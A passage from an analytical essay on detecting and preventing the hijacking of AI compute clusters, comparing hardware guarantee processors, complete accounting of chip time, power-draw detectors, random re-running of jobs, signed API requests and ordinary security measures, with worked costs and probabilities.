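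FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month, according to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large deployments by 2027, but they estimated that versions built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts work to replace older hardware in the most advanced AI development. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version that operators could add to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed the approach as needing research and development, and noted that nobody had published the performance cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor.

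### Complete accounting

Approvals and certificates don't reveal work that nobody declared. Complete accounting finds it by matching all of a chip's running time to approved jobs:

unexplained time = total chip time − approved work − confirmed idle time − maintenance

In the hijacked week, the example cluster has 172,032 GPU-hours. Customers' approved jobs account for 103,152 of these, and 210 idle chips account for another 35,280. If there was no maintenance, 33,600 hours remain unaccounted for, which is the amount the intruder used.

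Treaty inspectors could accept a small amount of unexplained chip time because they look for much larger projects, but an operator can't. If 1 per cent of the example cluster's time remained unexplained every week, an intruder could use ten chips continuously without standing out in the total.

Avellar proposes a simpler audit to check limits on how much computing power a cloud provider may sell to certain customers. For each job, the provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. It would then add up each customer's jobs and compare the result with the total hours billed. This could expose false billing, but it would miss an intruder who works outside the scheduler, because that work appears in neither the job records nor the bills.

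An intruder can also hide by sharing a chip with an approved job that leaves some capacity unused. The chip is already busy, so its busy time doesn't change. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector for this on one H200, using a current probe. The detector was trained only on approved inference and idling, so it needed no examples of misuse. It flagged every five-second window in which training ran alongside the inference. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training and inference took turns, with a median delay of three seconds.

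The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. That is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate 1,024 GPUs would raise about 2,800 false alarms a day. The test also used a small model. A provider whose customers choose their own workloads would struggle to record every approved kind of work in advance.

A contaminated recording is more dangerous because it may produce no alarms. Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, into the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, and the detector missed all the hidden training in one test run. It still caught training that ran alone, so a simple test of the alarm would not have revealed the fault. An intruder already using the cluster during the recording could cause the same problem by accident. The operator should therefore make the recording on freshly installed servers with no outside connection.

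Even a perfect meter can't confirm that approved work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that it did and leaves the proof to other methods. An intruder who controls the job list could declare work that never ran, so someone has to check a sample of the declared jobs.

### A protected log and an alarm

The log holds the approvals, the certificates and the chips' running times. Each new entry updates a running hash, as in measured boot, and the cluster sends the latest hash every minute to an outside party, which could be a customer or an auditor. An intruder then can't change an old entry unnoticed, though new entries could still be false. The outside party needs to see only the hashes, and knows to ask why if they stop arriving.

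Alarms should go to a named person who doesn't approve jobs, since an intruder may control the approver's account. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) rules out "phoning home" in FlexHEG designs without the device owner's permission and review. The rule is meant to protect owners from surveillance, but an operator that wants to find intruders could opt to send alarms. Changing the recipient should require two people's signatures, because a management-level intruder could otherwise redirect the messages.

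### Re-running random samples

Much of the work on checking declared jobs goes back to a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for verifying AI training. Petrie and Aarne describe how it works:

1. At random moments during training, the hardware hashes the chip's memory and stores the hash securely.
2. An auditor later asks for full copies of the memory that match the stored hashes, together with the code and data that explain how one copy led to the next.
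3. The auditor checks that explanation, for example by re-running the stretch between two copies on trusted machines and comparing the results.

Suppose a share p of the logged work is false and the auditor re-runs k randomly chosen segments. Each segment has a 1 − p chance of being honest, so the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Imagine that a management-level intruder mines on 200 chips for a week but records the work as tests of a language model. The log then contains 136,752 GPU-hours, of which 33,600, or 24.6 per cent, are false. Ten random segments would catch this with a probability of 1 − 0.754¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. A smaller theft needs more samples:

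| Chips stolen for a week | False share of the log | Segments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24.6% | 11 |
| 20 | 3.2% | 94 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 462 |

With segments of one GPU-hour, catching the four-chip theft would take less than half a per cent of the time that customers use. The formula assumes that the intruder can't predict which segments will be sampled and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed only half of them, ten segments would catch the 200-chip intruder about 73 per cent of the time. The scheme also depends on the cluster saving its state often enough to restart a job partway through.

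Baker and colleagues warn that someone could fake the evidence. Code that looks like training could copy finished values into the model instead of learning them, and a forger could join records from unrelated training runs. Auditors can inspect the code and test every transition between records, which takes little compute. Complete accounting also limits the computing power available for the forgery.

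Re-running a job can reveal a false description of the work, but not whether the job was properly authorised. If an intruder gets a real approval for a mining program and mines with it, the results match the record. Re-running also can't sample a job that is missing from the log, so it must be combined with complete accounting.

Inference used to be hard to check because language models choose words partly at random, so two honest runs can differ. *DiFR* (2025) has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, so that honest runs should differ only slightly. With only 300 tokens (words or parts of words), the method could distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter almost perfectly. Anyone can already spot-check providers of open models by requesting output with no randomness and running the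 same query on a trusted copy of the model.

This check could expose an intruder who replaced a customer's model with a compressed one to free up memory for mining. But if the intruder only sends queries to the customer's model, the outputs are genuine and the check passes.

### The example cluster with the full scheme

If the Malaysian provider installs all seven parts, the outcome depends more on whether the intruder can produce a valid approval than on the intruder's level.

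| Intruder | Cannot produce an approval | Can produce an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Job level | The job doesn't start, or the log lists it as unsigned | The job looks like the customer's |
| Host level | The miner has no approval, and its running time is unexplained | The miner looks like an approved job |
| Management level | The intruder can reserve chips but not use them unnoticed | Every record matches |

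A job-level intruder with only a stolen password cannot start a job if the provider blocks unsigned work. If the provider only logs unsigned work and the alarm takes a minute, the intruder gets 200 GPU-minutes, a little over three GPU-hours. Blocking also stops an intruder who uses an exposed copy of Ray, as long as the approval covers the scripts that Ray runs as well as Ray itself. If the approver has signed for anything that Ray accepts, the intruder's job passes.

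A host-level intruder can start a miner without the scheduler and falsify the management library, as in REF3364. Neither step hides the miner from the guarantee processor, which monitors programs on their way to the GPU. If the intruder instead altered an approved program after it had loaded, the launch measurement would remain correct, and the provider would depend on the guarantee processor to detect operations that don't match the approved program. If a customer's job finished in five days of a seven-day approval, an intruder could also use the remaining two, so approvals should expire when the job ends.

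The scheme is weakest against a management-level intruder who takes over the approval service. The service would sign the intruder's jobs, the chips would accept them, and the accounting would balance. Re-running the jobs would help only if the intruder had lied about the program. Requiring two of three people to approve large jobs reduces the danger. If the intruder had an independent 1 per cent chance of holding each person's key, the chance of holding at least two would be about 0.03 per cent. But this calculation fails if all three people approve jobs through the same web page, because one break-in could then deceive them all.

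An employee with a genuine signing key can still run private work, but the log would hold a signed record with the employee's name. That record may deter some people and would help an investigator.

### Stolen access to a hosted model

In the hardest case, the intruder never runs a program. Many providers host models that customers query over the internet with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Anyone who copies the key can send queries at the customer's expense, a practice that security companies call LLMjacking.

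Suppose the intruder steals a customer's key and sends enough queries to keep 200 of the provider's chips busy for a week. An authorised engineer approved the model, the server loaded the right files, and the accounting assigns every hour to a real service. Re-running a sample reproduces the answers. The power readings look like inference because the chips are doing inference. If the extra queries resemble the customer's own, workload-level reports have the same distribution as in a week when the customer was legitimately busier.

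The provider therefore needs authorisation for each request:

request = Sign_c(H(prompt), model, time, n)

Here c is a key in the customer's hardware and n is a number the customer uses only once. A thief who copied an old request couldn't reuse it, and couldn't sign a new one without the hardware. Signing takes far less computing than answering a query, so the main burden is changing customers' software.

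Signed requests don't help if the intruder controls the server that signs them. They also don't help much when the customer runs a public service, such as a chatbot, whose server signs whatever its users type. An intruder could steal a user's account, or find a flaw in the chatbot that lets outsiders send queries. The provider would see valid requests from the customer, and only the customer could tell which user was behind them, so each company in the chain would have to check its own users.

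Counting and spending limits cover some of this gap. The customer can keep its own count of queries and compare it with the provider's every day, much as Braiins advised mining companies to do with their pools. If someone used a stolen key from elsewhere, the provider's count would be higher. An intruder inside the customer's server might add to both counts, but a limit would still reduce the loss. If the customer normally uses 20 chips and sets a limit of 25, an intruder could take only five chips without interrupting the customer's own work. That would be 840 GPU-hours a week, or 2.5 per cent of the original theft.

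### Objections

Many critics doubt that hardware can provide this much security. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. They add that flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture. They would therefore move some of the checking to separate devices, which can be kept simple and replaced more cheaply. A remote intruder could exploit only some of these flaws, but Ansari describes the guarantee processor as a single point of failure. An operator could start by using it only to log jobs, so that a fault wouldn't stop customers' work.

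Researchers may object that signed jobs would slow them down, because they change their code many times a day and every edit produces a new hash. Petrie and Aarne aim for little disruption to development, but nobody has shown that a full system would achieve it. The provider could set aside 32 chips for unsigned experiments. An intruder who took over all 32 for a week would get 5,376 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the theft in the example.

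Confidentiality is a harder problem. Approvals and logs can use hashes, which don't reveal a customer's code, but an auditor who re-runs a training segment needs the code, data and model. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, or releasing them after a delay. Customers could also re-run samples of their own work. This suits hijack detection because customers want to know whether the provider's record is true. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

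Petrie and Aarne guess that spending 1 to 2 per cent of a data centre's cost on the hardware might be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, and 5 per cent if regulations required it. At $30,000 a chip, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, the example cluster's accelerators cost about $31 million, so 1 to 2 per cent would be roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The scheme would have to prevent two to six hijacks of a week each to save computing time worth that much at market prices. The provider would lose less than the market price from each hijack, so preventing hijacks may not be enough reason for it to buy the hardware. The case is stronger if the same hardware also satisfies an export licence or protects customers' models.

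A gatekeeper on every chip also gives power to whoever writes its rules. Petrie and colleagues would require several parties to sign each rule change and would let chips return to a basic, permanently approved set of rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also recommends separating the enclosure's self-destruct mechanism from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. For hijacking, a simpler safeguard is to let the operator hold the approval keys, with no role for a government. But once the hardware is in place, a government could demand a say in the rules.

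### What ordinary security can do

All five hijacks described earlier began with an exposed service, a known flaw or a stolen credential, all weaknesses that ordinary security addresses. None of the intruders had to defeat a hardware protection to get in.

Requiring a login for the scheduler and closing it to the internet would have blocked the route that ShadowRay and REF3364 used. These measures wouldn't stop someone with a stolen password, but short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do. If a copied credential expires after an hour and the provider stops the jobs started with it at the same time, an intruder on 200 chips gets at most 200 GPU-hours. If the provider doesn't stop them, a seven-day job could continue long after the credential expires. Short-lived credentials also don't help if the intruder has access to the machine or account that renews them.

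Network limits make hijacked chips less useful to an intruder. If servers can contact only approved addresses, cryptocurrency mining software can't reach its pool unless the intruder finds a permitted route. An intruder who trains a model doesn't need a pool, but has to copy the model out. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying a 10-billion-parameter model of 20 gigabytes would take about five and a half hours, which gives the operator time to notice. Customers who legitimately move large models would need exceptions, and an intruder in one of their accounts could use those exceptions.

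These measures cost little and would probably stop more hijacks today than a guarantee processor would in several years. They are weaker once an intruder controls a server, though power meters and switch records still provide some independent evidence. A guarantee processor would add finer detail by recording which program used a chip, and it could block a program before it ran. It would also give evidence to outsiders who have no reason to trust the operator's records.

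Hardware-held signing keys are a better first purchase than guarantee processors. If 50 approvers each needed a $50 device, the provider would spend $2,500, less than a hundredth of the lowest estimate for the processors. The provider would still have to change its scheduler to reject unsigned jobs. A host-level intruder could bypass the scheduler, so the provider would also have to keep checking outside readings for chips that are busy without an approval.
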